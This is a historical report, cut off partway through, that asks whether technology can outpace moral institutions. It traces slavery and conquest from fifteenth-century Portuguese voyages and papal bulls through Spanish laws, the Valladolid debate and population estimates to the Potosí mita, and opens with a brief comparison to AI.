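# Can technological change outpace moral institutions? Slavery, colonial wealth and the comparison with AI

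## The claim, and what Europeans believed about slavery before 1492

The claim that technological change can outpace moral institutions means that a society can gain the power to do something profitable before it has the means to judge it or stop it. A technological shock here is a new technique, route or resource that quickly changes what is possible or profitable. A moral institution is a body or rule through which people judge conduct and try to restrain it, such as a church, court, statute, profession or campaign. The sociologist William Ogburn named the general idea "cultural lag" in 1922. This report's main historical example is the Atlantic economy that grew up after Columbus's 1492 voyage, in which Europeans conquered indigenous peoples of the Americas and shipped millions of enslaved Africans there to work.

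Some writers on artificial intelligence now draw on the same history. Carvalho (2025), for instance, describes an unlikely but very bad outcome in which AI of human-level general ability concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho calls colonialism's cultural devastation of indigenous societies the closest precedent. Whether the history supports this sort of comparison depends on who objected, how early they did so, what law followed, and whether anyone obeyed it.

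### Three forms of the claim

In its broad form, the claim is nearly impossible to refute, because almost any past cruelty can be described as a case of morals lagging behind technology. It is easier to test when split into three narrower claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

A lag of judgement occurs when a harm spreads before people with influence recognise it as wrong. The definition specifies influence because some people always knew slavery was wrong. Christopher Brown, a historian of the British Empire and the slave trade at Columbia University, stressed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that enslaved men and women did whatever they could to get out of slavery, alone and together, and that it is right to see their revolts as antislavery too. This form of the claim therefore requires a long period in which bishops, judges, ministers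 and writers saw the practice and found nothing wrong with it, so an early protest from someone of standing counts against it.

Lag of enforcement is a different failure, in which people in authority recognise the wrong, and perhaps outlaw it, but nobody enforces the rule effectively. Evidence for it would include a law that predates the end of the practice by decades, together with officials who knew the law and either ignored it or tried to apply it and failed. Prompt obedience would be evidence against it, as would the absence of any rule to enforce.

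In a reversal, moral or legal institutions change to permit or defend the profitable practice. This is the most damaging of the three charges and the hardest to prove, because it requires showing that the institutions began to permit the practice only after it became profitable. If lawyers and clergy had always allowed a practice and merchants then found a way to do more of it, that would not be a reversal.

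That last possibility is also the sceptic's best reply to the idea. If Europeans already accepted slavery before they had ocean-going ships, the ships carried an old practice further, and the harm grew while morals stayed as they had been for centuries. There would have been no healthy set of norms for technology to overtake. Assessing this reply requires looking at what Europeans believed beforehand.

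Each historical section below gives four dates where they exist: the shock, the first recorded objection, the first protective law, and the end of the practice. A long gap between the shock and the first recorded objection suggests a lag of judgement, and one between the protective law and the end of the practice suggests a lag of enforcement. The evidence for reversal is what lawmakers permitted between these dates, because reversal doesn't produce a gap itself. Surviving records come mostly from the literate and powerful, so people may have objected long before the first recorded objection.

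### The rules Europeans inherited

Slavery was ordinary in the ancient and medieval world. Brown calls it a norm rather than an exception, and his examples include classical Greece, the Roman Republic and Empire, the trade in captives across the Sahara, and the Viking raids around the North Sea and the Mediterranean. He also thinks that seeing a problem with slavery never took much moral insight, and that wherever defences of it survive, someone must have been questioning it.

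Aristotle gave the most famous defence of slavery in the *Politics*. He held that some people are slaves by nature because they can follow reason in others but lack enough of it to direct their own lives, so a master's rule benefits both parties. Brown's inference is safe in this case, since Aristotle was answering people who held that slavery rested only on convention and force. The inference is weaker elsewhere, because a surviving justification shows that someone raised the question but is poor evidence of how many people cared about the answer.

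Roman lawyers took a different approach, which mattered more in practice. *Justinian's Institutes*, a textbook the emperor issued for law students in the sixth century, distinguishes the law of nature, which nature has taught to all animals, from the law of nations, which all peoples observe. Slavery belongs to the law of nations and is contrary to the law of nature, since "by the law of nature all men from the beginning were born free". The textbook traces slavery to the taking of captives in war. It derives the word for a slave from generals who preserved and sold their captives instead of killing them, which presents enslavement as a kind of mercy. A person could become a slave by capture, by birth to an enslaved mother, or, under Rome's own civil law, by colluding in his own sale after the age of twenty to share the price.

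This position is strange, but the jurists who held it seem not to have been troubled by the contradiction. Justinian's Institutes describes natural laws as fixed forever by divine providence, and the law of nations as the product of natural reason. Slavery belonged to the law of nations, so it was reasonable and legally valid even though it was against nature. Unlike a follower of Aristotle, a Roman lawyer did not need to believe anything about the captive's mind. He could accept that the man in front of him was born free and still enforce the sale.

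Western scholars rediscovered Justinian's compilation, and with it this doctrine, after about 1100, according to *Due Process, Equality, and Slavery in Later Roman Law*, a collection of translated sources. Kings then drew on the compilation for their own codes. In the *Siete Partidas*, a law code of about 1265, Alfonso X of Castile praised liberty as natural but treated slavery as part of the law of nations, with no hint that it was improper. Europe's most learned legal tradition had therefore acknowledged that slavery was unnatural for some nine hundred years before Columbus sailed, and lawyers had drawn no practical conclusion from it. New technology cannot explain this gap between principle and practice, because the gap existed before the technology did.

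Religion did limit who could be enslaved. Almost anyone in the Mediterranean could be taken captive, and Brown notes that no race was marked out for slavery as such; people regarded it as a misfortune that might befall them. But during the Middle Ages, Christians and Muslims alike came to believe that people of their own religion ought to be exempt, and they took slaves from outside it. This rule protected many people within each religion and left everyone else exposed. Ships that could reach new peoples would therefore enlarge the exposed group without any change to the rule.

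Within these rules, people did object to things that slavers did, but Brown finds no organised movement against slavery itself before the eighteenth century. Earlier antislavery consisted of "specific challenges to specific practices among specific people". He includes even the mid-sixteenth-century Spanish debate over the conquest of the Americas among these. Such challenges do not by themselves show opposition to slavery, since a churchman who denounced a raid on converts did not necessarily see anything wrong with a slave market.

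### Caravels, captives and sugar before Columbus

Portuguese expansion began as a crusade. King John I took the Moroccan port of Ceuta in 1415, and his son Prince Henry, later known as "the Navigator", spent the next decades sending ships down the African coast. He wanted allies against the Muslims of North Africa, converts, and knowledge of the lands to the south. Wind and current run south along the Saharan shore, so the voyage out was easy but the return was hard. The caravel, a ship some 20 to 30 metres long with triangular sails, could sail closer to the wind than a square-rigged ship, and pilots learned to head far out into the Atlantic to find westerly winds that would carry them home.

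Before Portugal opened its own sea route, West African captives reached the Mediterranean through North Africa. Portugal took roughly a decade to go from first passing Cape Bojador, on the coast of Western Sahara, to running a regulated business. Gil Eannes rounded the cape in 1434, and in 1441 or 1442 Antão Gonçalves brought back the first captives taken beyond it. By October 1443 the Portuguese crown had forbidden anyone to sail past the cape without Henry's licence.

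The Atlantic islands were the other precedent for Caribbean plantation slavery. Madeira was uninhabited when Portuguese settlers began to arrive in about 1420, so farmers had to bring in workers. By the end of the century, it was one of Europe's main suppliers of sugar. Enslaved Canary Islanders and Africans worked in the cane fields alongside free tenants and hired workers, but remained a minority of the population. São Tomé, off equatorial Africa, was more like the later Caribbean colonies because its colonists relied mainly on enslaved Africans, though its sugar production peaked after 1500.

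Before any European planter had seen the Caribbean, the Portuguese already had the ships, the trade in captives and a sugar island that used slave labour, so Columbus's voyage is not a clean starting point. The voyage added an enormous amount of land. Anyone measuring a lag has to decide whether to start from 1434, 1441 or 1492, and the choice can change the result by half a century.

### A protective order and two papal grants

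The Canary Islands, unlike Madeira, had inhabitants, and slavers raided them. In January 1435 Pope Eugene IV issued *Sicut Dudum*, the first objection in this story to have the force of law. He was responding to reports from Ferdinand, the bishop at Rubicon in the islands, that Christians had landed and carried off islanders of both sexes. Some captives were already baptised, and others had been tricked with a promise of baptism and safety. The pope ordered the faithful to free every captive from the islands within fifteen days of the letter's publication in their own area, and to take no ransom. Anyone who refused was automatically excommunicated, and nobody could lift the excommunication, except at the point of death, until the offender had freed the captives and restored their goods.

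Eugene called the raiders' acts "illicit and evil deeds", so people with influence did recognise a wrong in this case. His reasons were narrower than a modern reader might hope. He complained that fear of slavery was putting the remaining islanders off baptism. He ordered the release of anyone taken from the islands, but his ban on future enslavement, which carried penalties, again drew a religious line and protected only the baptised and those freely seeking baptism.

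The order did not end the enslavement of Canary Islanders, which Castilian conquerors were still carrying out in the 1490s, sixty years after the fifteen-day deadline. *Sicut Dudum*, a note on the letter by the Italian diocese of Forlì, dates a nearly identical text to December 1434, lists nine later papal condemnations from 1462 to 1912, and describes the series as not very effective. Some of the later condemnations concerned new places and new victims, so the repetition is weaker evidence of disobedience than it looks. The dates fit a lag in enforcement. Raids were already under way in the early fifteenth century, an objection and a protective order had followed by 1435, and the practice had not ended by 1492.

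Seventeen years after Eugene's letter, Nicholas V took the opposite position. In *Dum Diversas* (1452) he gave the king of Portugal permission to invade and subjugate Muslims, pagans and other "enemies of Christ" wherever they might be and, in the translation in Searchable Museum's *Present to Past*, "to reduce their persons into perpetual servitude". In *The Bull Romanus Pontifex (1455)*, he praised Henry's campaigns and backed the Portuguese search for a route around Africa to India. He extended the earlier permission to everything Portugal had taken or would take from "infidels or pagans", and confirmed Portugal's exclusive right of conquest from Cape Bojador through Guinea and beyond. He noted with approval that the Portuguese had brought home many Africans, some seized by force and others bought, and that many had become Christians.

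Within twenty years, popes used the threat of excommunication both to protect victims of slave raids and to protect a slave-trading monopoly. Eugene's letter threatened people who kept captured islanders, and made absolution depend on freeing them. Nicholas's letter threatened anyone who sailed or traded in Portugal's zone without a licence, and made absolution depend on satisfying the king and the prince.

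In the 1455 bull, Nicholas permitted the Portuguese to enslave non-Christians they conquered. Modern readers disagree about how much this granted. LDHI's *African Laborers for a New Empire*, an online history exhibition, describes the bull as a right to enslave anyone south of Cape Bojador and as a declaration that all sub-Saharan Africans should be slaves for ever. The second claim goes too far, because Nicholas did not declare a whole population enslaved, though the difference may have been slight for Africans facing Portuguese raids.

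In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV apologised for the Church's role in slavery in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical that also deals with artificial intelligence. He wrote that Rome had acted to "regulate and legitimize forms of subjugation" at the request of sovereigns, and that nobody could deny the Church's delay in denouncing slavery, even if those decisions should not be judged by today's standards (ABC News, *Pope Leo XIV makes historic apology for Holy See's own role*). Arnold (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV builds on teachings of prior pontiffs with apology*, quotes the Catholic apologist Tom Nash, who argues that Nicholas's bulls were prudential judgments for a particular time and place and never taught that slavery was just. Nash may well be right about doctrine, but that makes little difference to the charge of reversal, which concerns what the Church chose to allow when it had the authority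 to forbid it.

The timing supports that charge, since the first captives from beyond Bojador reached Portugal a decade before *Dum Diversas* permitted the trade. Nicholas declared that he was acting unprompted, but this was a stock formula that spared the recipient the usual fees, and popes seldom made such grants without a petition. However, Eugene had condemned only the enslavement of converts, not slavery as a whole, and Christians had long enslaved Muslim captives, so a canon lawyer could accept both popes' letters without contradiction. The scope of the permission is the hardest part to defend as mere continuity, because it extended to pagan peoples who had no connection to Islam, and the old excuse of war against a hostile faith did not apply to them. Nicholas knew that Henry hoped to subdue such peoples, and he said so in the bull.

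The grants also make it harder to treat technology as advancing independently of institutions. Acemoglu (2025), in *Institutions, Technology and Prosperity*, argues that institutions, norms and ideologies influence both how a society distributes resources with the technology it has and which technological choices it makes. The Guinea voyages fit this argument, since Henry's licences and Nicholas's monopoly helped to decide who sailed south and gave them legal title to what they seized, including people.

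## The Spanish conquest and the laws meant to protect indigenous peoples, 1492 to 1620

Columbus was looking for a way to Asia but found no silk or spices to pay for the trip, and by 1495 he was shipping captives from the Caribbean to the slave markets of Spain. He already knew the slave trade from visiting São Jorge da Mina, a new Portuguese fort in what is now Ghana, about ten years before his first crossing. In History News Network's *The Other Slavery*, an interview about his 2016 book, the historian Andrés Reséndez thinks Columbus could see there how a European outpost on another continent might thrive by selling various goods, including people.

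### Early objections, and laws with exceptions

King Ferdinand and Queen Isabella doubted almost at once whether anyone could lawfully enslave the captives Columbus was sending to Spain. They told him to stop sending them until a committee had decided the question, which took five years, as Reséndez recounts in SPLC's *Episode 7, Season 2*, a podcast for teachers. Under the old rules in Mediterranean markets, a seller had to show that a captive was an enemy of Christianity and of the European kingdoms, taken in a proper war. Slavers could hardly meet this test, because the islanders were not Muslims and had attacked nobody in Europe. In 1500 the crown ordered the release of captives whom Columbus had sent to Spain.

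The first recorded objection from people with power came about three years after the shock, and the first protective order about eight years after it. This suggests that moral judgement did not lag far behind, at least at court. But even the court did not keep to the order. In 1503 Isabella allowed colonists to enslave islanders who were cannibals. She also told the governor of Hispaniola (now Haiti and the Dominican Republic) to make its people work for the Spaniards, nominally as free people earning wages. This arrangement grew into the encomienda, a grant of an indigenous community's labour or tribute to a colonist, who owed the community protection and religious teaching in return.

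Reséndez describes Isabella as an early champion of indigenous people. Fisher (2017), in *Hidden Servitude*, an otherwise admiring review of Reséndez's book, has reservations about the passages on the "good intentions" of Spanish monarchs. The orders of 1503 suggest that he is right. Colonists could now lawfully hold three kinds of slaves: cannibals, captives from a just war, and people bought from indigenous owners. Reséndez says that cannibalism did exist in places, but that reports of it multiplied because colonists could sell cannibals as slaves.

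Public protest came later, on 21 December 1511, when the Dominican friar Antonio de Montesinos told the colonists of Hispaniola from the pulpit that their cruelty to the islanders had put them in mortal sin. According to Albertus Magnus College's *By what right?*, the island's whole Dominican community composed the sermon and chose him to deliver it. In the Spanish text given by Currículum Nacional's *El actuar de los conquistadores con los nativos de América*, he asked by what authority the colonists had made war on peaceful people in their own lands, and accused them of working those people to death for gold without feeding them or treating their illnesses. He then asked, "Are these not men? Have they no rational souls?"

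The words of the sermon come from Bartolomé de las Casas, whose account appears in English as *The Cry of Montesinos* (2022). He wrote it decades later, when he had a cause to promote, so the wording is less certain than the event. Ferdinand's angry letter to the island's governor in 1512 confirms that the sermon took place. Las Casas was himself a colonist on the island with an encomienda in 1511. He would spend fifty years working to protect indigenous peoples, but he kept forced workers until 1514, three years after the best-known sermon on the subject.

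The friars and the colonists both sent spokesmen to Spain, and Ferdinand called a committee of lawyers and theologians. Their work became the Laws of Burgos of December 1512, Spain's first general code for the treatment of indigenous people. The code barred colonists from beating islanders or calling them dogs, and from sending women more than four months pregnant to the mines. Workers were to have forty days' rest after five months of digging gold. Ferdinand had answered the friars' question about authority with rules about working conditions, and the code confirmed the encomienda. It required colonists to move communities next to Spanish settlements, burn their old houses so that nobody would go back, and keep a third of their workers in the mines. The crown was to pay the inspectors who enforced the code partly in grants of indigenous workers, which gave them a stake in the system.

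Conquest on the mainland raised the question again. In 1513 the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios wrote the *Requerimiento* ("requirement") for commanders to read aloud before they attacked. It stated that a pope had given the listeners' lands to the Castilian crown and that they must accept the Church and the monarch as their rulers. If they refused, the Spaniards would make war on them and enslave them with their wives and children, and the resulting deaths would be the listeners' own fault. Only people captured in a just war could lawfully be enslaved, so the crown's lawyers needed a procedure for making a war just, and the *Requerimiento* allowed them to treat refusal as the justification.

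Commanders read the text in Spanish to people who could not understand it. The chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, who sailed with the expedition that first carried it, described a reading to an empty village. *Thoughts on Bartolome de las Casas OP* describes him as despising indigenous people so much that he ruled out any real cooperation with them, which makes his testimony more believable. He later asked the jurist Palacios Rubios whether the reading satisfied a Christian conscience, and reported that Palacios Rubios laughed and said yes, if the commander did it properly.

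### A ban, a papal bull and a lecture, 1530 to 1539

Charles V, Ferdinand's grandson and successor, banned all new enslavement of indigenous people in August 1530, even of captives taken in a just war. Colonists objected that soldiers would not fight without captives to sell, and in 1534 he withdrew the ban. This is as clear a reversal as any in the Spanish conquest, since the same ruler recognised the wrong and then permitted it again under pressure from the people who profited.

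Pope Paul III then went further than any pope before him. In *Sublimis Deus* (1537) he declared that the peoples of the Americas were true human beings, capable of Christian faith, and that nobody was allowed to take their liberty or property, even if they were not Christians. Eugene IV had protected islanders who were baptised or preparing for baptism. Paul removed that condition and extended the protection to any peoples Christians might later discover. In a separate letter to the archbishop of Toledo, he made excommunication the penalty for violations. Charles protested that the pope had interfered with royal rights, and in 1538 Paul withdrew the letter, which left the declaration in place but without a penalty to enforce it.

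In January 1539, the Dominican theologian Francisco de Vitoria gave a lecture at the University of Salamanca on whether Spain had any right to be in the Americas. He first argued that the inhabitants had owned the land before the Spaniards came, publicly and privately, as truly as Christians owned theirs, and that neither sin nor unbelief cancelled ownership. He rejected the claim that they lacked reason, since they had cities, magistrates, marriage and trade. He then rejected the usual Spanish claims to the land. He argued that the emperor was not lord of the whole world, and that the pope had no worldly power over unbelievers and so could not give their lands away, which invalidated the *Requerimiento*. He also argued that refusing to become Christian did not justify a war against them.

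Vitoria then set out titles he considered valid. He argued that Spaniards had a right to travel, trade and preach, and could use force if local rulers stopped them without cause. They could also defend converts, or innocent people whom a tyrant meant to sacrifice. Readers could use the first half of the lecture to condemn the conquest or the second half to defend keeping its results. In November 1539 Charles ordered the head of Vitoria's convent to stop the friars from discussing the subject and to collect any copies of what they had said.

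### The New Laws and the revolt in Peru

Three years later Charles adopted much of the reformers' programme. Las Casas had joined the Dominicans after an attempt at peaceful colonisation at Cumaná, in what is now Venezuela, ended in disaster, and had become the best-known lobbyist for indigenous people at court. The New Laws of November 1542 again banned the enslavement of indigenous people for any reason. According to Burkholder's *New Laws of 1542*, Charles also prohibited new encomienda grants and ordered that existing ones return to the crown when their holders died. He also stripped encomiendas from those responsible for the recent civil war among the Spaniards of Peru.

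Conscience was only one of the motives for the New Laws. Encomiendas that passed from father to son would in time have created a hereditary nobility an ocean away from the king. Sacramento State's *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542* describes the dispute as one between "feudalists", who liked the encomienda because it reproduced Old World society, and "regalists", who wanted to keep power in royal hands. The reformers got their law partly because its terms suited the Crown's finances and strengthened its authority. This helps to explain why Charles dropped the ban on inheritance when it began to threaten his hold on Peru.

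The first viceroy of Peru, Blasco Núñez Vela, arrived in 1544 and insisted on enforcing the laws as written. The encomenderos rebelled under Gonzalo Pizarro, a brother of the conqueror Francisco. In October 1545 Charles gave way to the revolt and the colonists' lobbying, and allowed encomenderos to pass their grants to an heir for a second "life", or generation. The rebels killed the viceroy in battle near Quito in January 1546. Charles's next envoy, Pedro de la Gasca, won settlers back with the inheritance concession and new grants, then defeated Pizarro and had him executed in 1548.

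In New Spain, the viceroyalty centred on Mexico, Antonio de Mendoza held back the contested clauses and had no rebellion. Burkholder calls him the wiser viceroy. He was wiser if the aim was to keep the province quiet and loyal, but the communities living under encomiendas gained nothing from his prudence. The encomenderos kept their workers, just as they did where the other viceroy tried to enforce the law and died. The crown had too few soldiers in the Americas to impose the law on the encomenderos, who supplied those soldiers.

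The ban on slavery remained law, but owners could keep the people they held if they could show legal papers for them. By 1546 Las Casas was asking for a special council to look into how half-heartedly officials were applying the ban.

The law did free some people. Spaniards had shipped more than 2,500 indigenous slaves to Spain, and the crown sent officials to look for those whom households were holding illegally. Records survive of more than a hundred court cases in which indigenous people sued for their freedom. Reséndez tells of Beatriz, who arrived near Seville at thirteen or fourteen, carrying a baby, and worked there for over twenty years before she heard that the king had declared her people free. She ran away, found the lawyers the crown provided and sued. She could no longer speak a language of the Americas. Since African slavery was still lawful, her owner's lawyer tried to make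 it seem that she came from somewhere else, and asked her whether her homeland had elephants or camels.

### Las Casas and Sepúlveda at Valladolid

In April 1550 Charles suspended new conquests and called a panel of theologians and royal councillors to Valladolid to decide how Spain could justly carry them out. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar who had translated Aristotle's *Politics* into Latin and had never been to the Americas, argued for war for about three hours. Las Casas answered by reading from a treatise for five days.

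Sepúlveda defended the conquest by arguing that indigenous peoples were barbarous in Aristotle's sense and would do better under wiser rulers, and that idolatry and other crimes against nature deserved punishment. He also thought conquest would clear the way for missionaries, who could not preach safely while people were free to kill them. His most troubling argument was that everyone has a duty to rescue innocent people from murder, so a war to stop rulers in Mexico from sacrificing them was an act of charity. He put the number sacrificed in New Spain at more than twenty thousand a year. He did not defend everything the conquerors had done, and he said that he wanted indigenous people governed firmly for their own good, but not robbed or all enslaved.

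Las Casas denied that the peoples of the Americas fitted Aristotle's category of natural slaves. He accepted that some individuals may lack the reason to govern themselves, but argued that they are rare in any nation and that God would not have filled half a hemisphere with them. Like Vitoria, he pointed to the cities, laws and crafts of the Americas. He also argued that the Church had no authority to punish idolatry among people who had never belonged to it. He did not think war would help the missionaries, because force could produce only false conversions and a lasting hatred of Christianity.

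Las Casas agreed that there is a duty to save the innocent, but he argued that it does not permit a rescue that kills more innocent people than it saves, and he thought the Spaniards had killed vastly more. He added that people who practiced human sacrifice were making an understandable mistake. They believed they owed their gods their most valuable possession, and armed foreigners could not expect to change their minds immediately. Las Casas claimed that there had been fewer than fifty victims a year in New Spain. He was almost certainly wrong about that, since archaeologists have uncovered hundreds of skulls from a single rack in Mexico City. His argument still holds, though, as long as the wars killed more people than the sacrifices did.

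Neither man thought Spain should leave the Americas. Las Casas accepted that the papal grant gave the Castilian crown a role there, and held that the role was to protect preachers. He had also once recommended bringing in enslaved Africans to spare indigenous workers, which he later regretted. The judges never issued a collective verdict, and both speakers claimed to have won. Sepúlveda could not get a licence to print his book in Spain. In ordinances of 1573, Philip II told his subjects to speak of "discovery" instead of "conquest" and allowed force only after peaceful persuasion had failed.

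### Slavery by royal permission after 1542

The standard account, which LDHI repeats, is that the New Laws abolished indigenous slavery. Reséndez is more sceptical in *The Other Slavery*, from the Harvard Center for International Development. He writes that the crown outlawed the practice and made real efforts to enforce the law, but colonists evaded it by renaming what they were doing. In both accounts, enforcement lagged behind the law.

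In 2023 the historian Nancy van Deusen challenged that picture. She found that between 1547 and 1620 the king, his Council of the Indies, or viceroys and high courts acting in his name authorised the enslavement of at least fifteen indigenous groups in at least ten places, sometimes for life and sometimes for a fixed term. The first authorisation came five years after the New Laws, when the Council let colonists in Puerto Rico enslave the Kalinago, whom Spaniards called Caribs.

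Colonists had two ways to get such permission. They could ask for a favour (*gracia*), by which the king or Council exempted someone from a rule. More often they went through ordinary government business (*gobierno*), sending a petition that could end in a decree. The Puerto Rico case took about a year. Residents of San Juan gathered sworn answers to set questions about Carib raids, and in 1546 two legal representatives carried the file to Spain. The Council found the arguments sound and made an exception. Residents of other islands then copied the wording into their own requests. A decree of 1558 still spared women, boys under fourteen and the people of Trinidad, but by 1580 further petitions had removed the protection for women and for Trinidad.

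In 1556 the Council approved the enslavement of the Lacandón people of Guatemala and southern Mexico, while insisting that it had not altered or revoked the New Laws. The request had come from Tomás Casillas, who had succeeded Las Casas as bishop of Chiapas and had at first shared his views. Similar decisions followed. In 1574 the viceroy of New Spain allowed soldiers to hold captured Chichimeca for thirteen years, and the king approved twelve years for the Tocobaga of Florida at the request of a governor who stood to profit. Pijao captives in what is now Colombia could be held for twenty years and branded on the hand.

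Money partly explains why the enslavement of indigenous people persisted despite the laws. After 1573 the crown stopped paying for expeditions into unconquered territory, so local governments and encomenderos had to fund them. Commanders could recruit men without paying wages by promising them captives. Petitioners reported cannibalism, murdered priests and blocked roads. Some of the attacks were real, but the disputed land often lay near a mine or on the way to one.

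The quantity of law made it easier to grant exceptions without noticing a pattern. When a secretary of the Council began to go through its registers in 1563, he found 200 volumes holding over 10,000 legal provisions. By 1598 there were more than 110,000 pages. There was no central archive, and secretaries kept papers at home. No copy of the New Laws circulated in Asunción, in Paraguay, until after 1558. In the 1570s two officials opposed the enslavement of the Chiriguano people of Bolivia by citing the ban of 1530. The viceroy of Peru replied that he had never seen the ban and did not think it applied outside Mexico and Guatemala, and nearly everyone on the panel agreed. Yet in about 1598 a church treasurer in Chile was able to list other peoples whom the crown already allowed Spaniards to enslave, as part of his argument for enslaving the Reche-Mapuche.

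That campaign succeeded. In 1608 Philip III approved a war "of fire and blood" in Chile and the enslavement of captives, including boys from the age of ten and a half and girls from nine and a half. Opponents then changed his mind by lobbying him, and in 1612 he ordered his soldiers to fight only in defence and to take no more slaves. The news travelled slowly, and raiders went on taking captives. In 1615 the crown's prosecutor, Fernando Machado, toured the estates around Concepción to free people whom colonists had enslaved since the ban and were now calling "free servants". The town council told him that he was exceeding his powers. He tried to arrest its members, who barricaded themselves in a senior officer's house. The town's representative eventually persuaded him to accept the local interpretation of the law, and the servitude continued. Philip IV legalised the slavery again in 1625.

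Machado's defeat was a failure of enforcement. The rest of the evidence is harder to explain as colonists disobeying a good law, because the institution that issued the ban also issued licences to ignore it, so a colonist with a decree from the Council was not breaking the law. In the terms of the broader claim, this is closer to reversal, though the reversal was piecemeal and the general principle remained in place throughout.

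Several of the decisions that van Deusen lists as "crown-sanctioned", however, came from viceroys or regional courts rather than from Madrid, and the evidence against the king himself is stronger in some cases than in others. The New Laws also made it harder to enslave people. Before 1542 colonists could rely on blanket permissions, but afterwards they had to argue for each people separately and sometimes lost, as when the Council rejected a request for total war on the Chichimeca in 1585. Van Deusen accepts that Spaniards enslaved fewer people after 1542 than in the fifty years before, though even by 1620 one could not say that the practice had ended.

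### How many people died, and of what

Nobody counted the population of the Americas in 1492, so every figure is an estimate. Historians work back from tribute lists, baptisms and the reported sizes of armies, while archaeologists count houses and sites. Alexander Koch's team explains in The World's *European colonization of the Americas killed 10 percent of world population* (2019) that early twentieth-century scholars got very low totals by trusting colonial records made after the epidemics. Others got very high totals from generous assumptions about death rates or about how many people had paid tribute. One method based on tribute puts the population of central Mexico at 25.3 million in 1519, but a critic who reworked its uncertainties got a range of 2.2 to 28 million.

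Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019), in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, took 119 published population estimates from seven regions, added them together in every possible combination, and counted how often each total came up. They estimated that 60.5 million people lived in the Americas in 1492, with the middle half of the totals between 44.8 and 78.2 million. They had too few regional figures to repeat the exercise for 1600, so they used the median of existing estimates for the hemisphere, about 6 million. The difference is 54.5 million people, or 90% of the 1492 population.

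These figures are useful, but less precise than they look. The team deliberately made no judgement about which estimates were better, so a careless guess from 1950 counts as much as an estimate based on careful excavation. The range shows how much scholars disagree, so it would miss any error that most of them share. The 54.5 million figure is also the fall in population, which is not quite the same as the number of deaths.

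Ancient DNA suggests that many scholars did share an error, at least for the Caribbean. In *A genetic history of the pre-contact Caribbean*, Fernandes, Sirak and colleagues (2020) analysed the genomes of 174 ancient people, most of them from the islands, alongside 89 that others had published. In a small population, two people chosen at random are more likely to have a recent common ancestor, and so to share long stretches of identical DNA. The team measured these stretches on the X chromosomes of pairs of men and estimated an effective population size of 3,082 for Hispaniola and Puerto Rico combined (95% range 1,530 to 8,150). Effective size is roughly the number of people in an idealised breeding population that would produce the same genetic pattern. The actual population is usually three to ten times larger. The Florida Museum, where one of the co-authors works, gives the result as about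 10,000 to 50,000 people on the two islands.

Las Casas put the population of Hispaniola alone at 4 million, and one modern estimate reaches 8 million. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that even figures in the hundreds of thousands are too large. But their own estimate is hard to reconcile with a Spanish count of 1508, which found 60,000 indigenous people on Hispaniola after sixteen years of war and forced labour. That is more than the museum's upper figure for both islands before the conquest. Multiplying the top of the statistical range by ten gives about 81,500, which is consistent with the count only if losses before 1508 were modest. Either the count was too high or the islands had more people in 1492 than the central genetic estimate. The DNA also reflects roughly the last twenty generations before the sampled people lived, so it could miss rapid growth shortly before Columbus arrived.

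The causes are even harder to separate. Koch and colleagues assume that epidemics were the main cause and that war, slavery and famine added to the toll, but they do not measure how much each contributed. They do show that disease could have caused a collapse on this scale. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other infections arrived in succession among people with no immunity to them. If eight diseases each killed 30% of those still alive, only about 6% of the original population would remain. The timing of events in Mexico supports their view, since smallpox killed an estimated 30 to 50% of the population in 1520, before the Spaniards had defeated the Aztecs or organised the labour of indigenous people.

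On Hispaniola, by contrast, the population fell steeply before the first clear evidence of smallpox, which dates from 1518. Reséndez starts from 200,000 to 300,000 people at contact and argues that 95% of them had gone by 1517. By then Spaniards had forced the islanders into gold mines and, when workers ran short, had sent slaving voyages to islands without gold to capture replacements. His starting figure is far above the genetic estimate, but his argument depends only on the order of events, and a count of about 26,000 people in 1514 is far below any reasonable starting figure. His argument is weaker if other infections came earlier, as they may have. Koch and colleagues date the island's first outbreak to 1497, and Reséndez concedes that he cannot rule out unreported epidemics.

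He also describes how disease, overwork and raids reinforced one another, which makes it impossible to cleanly separate the deaths each caused. As workers died, raiders went to other islands to capture replacements and carried infection with them. Overworked and displaced people grew less food and had nobody to nurse them, so more of them died of illnesses they might otherwise have survived. No church or court in 1500 could have stopped smallpox, but rulers could have stopped the mines and the raids. On Hispaniola, most of the people the first general code was meant to protect were already dead when it came at the end of 1512.

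### Counting the enslaved

Reséndez estimates that between 2.5 and 5 million indigenous people were held as slaves in the Americas between 1492 and 1900. By comparison, slavers forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships across the Atlantic. Port officials and merchants recorded those voyages, while colonists often took indigenous captives overland and, after 1542, had good reason not to record the trade. Reséndez therefore divided the four centuries into fifty-year periods and the hemisphere into regions, and looked for the best available figure for each region in each period. Many of these figures came from other historians or from estimates made at the time. He says that he avoided the highest ones, which could have brought the total close to the African one, and that he offers the range as a baseline for others to revise.

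The total depends heavily on what counts as slavery. Reséndez includes any arrangement in which people were moved by force, could not leave, worked under violence or the threat of it, and received little or no pay. *What's in a Name?*, a scholarly review of his book, notes that this definition groups encomiendas, debt bondage, convict labour and the mita (the forced labour draft of the Andes) with outright slavery. Counting only people whom an owner could legally sell would give a smaller total. Reséndez uses the wider definition because colonists adopted many of these arrangements to get round the ban on slavery, and because the people who worked under them often described them as slavery or worse.

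## Silver refining and forced labour in the Andes, 1545 to 1812

The mita, a labour draft, is more closely tied to a new technique than any other arrangement that Reséndez counted as slavery. In the early 1570s Francisco de Toledo, the viceroy of Peru, brought a new method of refining silver to Potosí, a mining town in what is now Bolivia. He also began to draft Andean men to work there, and the draft lasted until 1812. The new method made it profitable to dig ore that miners could not previously refine, and the mines needed workers to dig it.

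### From wind furnaces to mercury

Diego Huallpa, an Andean prospector, apparently found the silver in 1545, on a mountain nearly 4,800 metres high. For the next 25 years Andean workers ran much of the business. Barragán Romano (2016), in *Dynamics of Continuity and Change*, compares the arrangement to sharecropping. Workers dug part of a mine at their own expense and largely for their own benefit, then smelted the ore and sold the silver in local markets. Their furnaces, called guairas, were small towers of stone or clay that burned llama dung and used the wind blowing down the slopes at sunset. Luis Capoche, a Spaniard who owned a mine and a refinery in Potosí, wrote in 1585 that early on the Indians had held all the riches of the kingdom.

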